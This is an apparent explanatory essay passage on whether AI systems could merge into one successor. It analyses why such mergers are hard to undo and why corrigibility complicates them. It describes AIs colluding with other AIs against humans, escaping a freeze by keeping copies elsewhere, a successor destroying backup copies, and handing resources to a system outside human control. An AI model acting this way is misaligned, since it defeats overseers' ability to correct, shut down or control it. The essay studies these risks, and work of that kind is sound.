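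A strong enough existing authority might be able to ensure that neither side of a merger keeps something back. Herman Kahn's book on nuclear war reportedly discussed giving every nuclear weapon to the United Nations, which would have raised the same problem for two rivals trying to disarm. AIs that merged while human governments could still inspect datacentres would have such an authority, although they might not want one if the merger would harm humans.

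### Undoing a merger

Many company mergers are later undone, including 46% of the acquisitions in Cronqvist and Pély's sample. A buyer that regrets a deal can usually sell what it bought, even if at a loss. Two AIs that have handed everything to a successor and shut down have no such option.

Splitting a merged AI wouldn't restore the original AIs' goals. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about identifying AI agents and holding someone liable for what they do, describes them as able to copy, split and merge at will. But dividing a successor into two copies would produce two agents with the same compromise goal, rather than one that cared only about trees and another that cared only about wells.

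The parents could store copies of themselves before the merger, but each would then have to worry that the other's copy might start running again and try to take everything back. The successor would also have a reason to destroy the copies, since neither original would pursue the compromise. To make the merger secure, the parents may have to give up the ability to undo it.

The parents could instead include a right to separate in the successor's goal. If the number of wells fell below a set minimum, the successor might have to restore both parents from sealed copies and divide the resources between them. But the parent that liked wells might have set the minimum high in the hope of separating, and the successor might waste resources keeping the number just above it. A more general right to separate if the merger "failed" would leave the successor to judge its own failure.

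A joint organisation is easier to leave because its members still have their own goals. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 merges with Deep-1, and within weeks the Chinese company freezes all running copies derived from Agent-4. Agent-4 survives in copies elsewhere, and the two AIs remain allies. AIs that rewrote their goals are somewhere in between. They still have their own assets and could physically separate, but neither would want its old goal back unless the compromise gave it a reason to.

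Mistakes that a company would eventually correct could be permanent in an AI successor. Unilever could sell SlimFast after tastes changed, but a successor that inherited a bad set of weights would have no reason to change them, because they would be right by its own standard.

### An AI that accepts correction

Some safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning they let people shut them down or change how they work. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* extends this requirement to an AI's successors, which is why merging is so difficult.

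Suppose a corrigible AI negotiates a merger with an AI that wants to make paperclips and accepts no correction. If people can alter the merged system, they could later remove its interest in paperclips, so the paperclip maker will refuse. If they can't alter it, the corrigible AI would be handing its resources to a system outside human control. A corrigible AI wouldn't do that without permission, and its overseers would be unwise to grant permission.

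Even two corrigible AIs could have trouble merging if they answered to different people. If an American AI and a Chinese one merged, their successor would need to know whose corrections to accept. The two governments might agree that it should obey only joint instructions, but they would then have to negotiate an agreement of their own. As Dai noted in 2008, developers could instead design an AI to benefit a whole group from the start. That would avoid a handover between AIs, though the group would still have to agree on what it wanted.

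Dai has repeatedly cited the difficulty of merging as a reason for pessimism about particular approaches to safety. How much a corrigible AI would lose by not merging depends on how much more merging achieves than ordinary cooperation. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefits of shared values with little effort. If he is right, a corrigible AI could trade with other AIs and lose fairly little.

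Corrigible AIs could also get some of the benefits without merging, since Wei Dai's argument about economies of scale applies equally to copies of one AI that are all corrigible to the same person. They would be at a disadvantage only in dealing with AIs that had different goals. People might even welcome that disadvantage, because an AI that can't give up human control is harder to recruit into a coalition against them.
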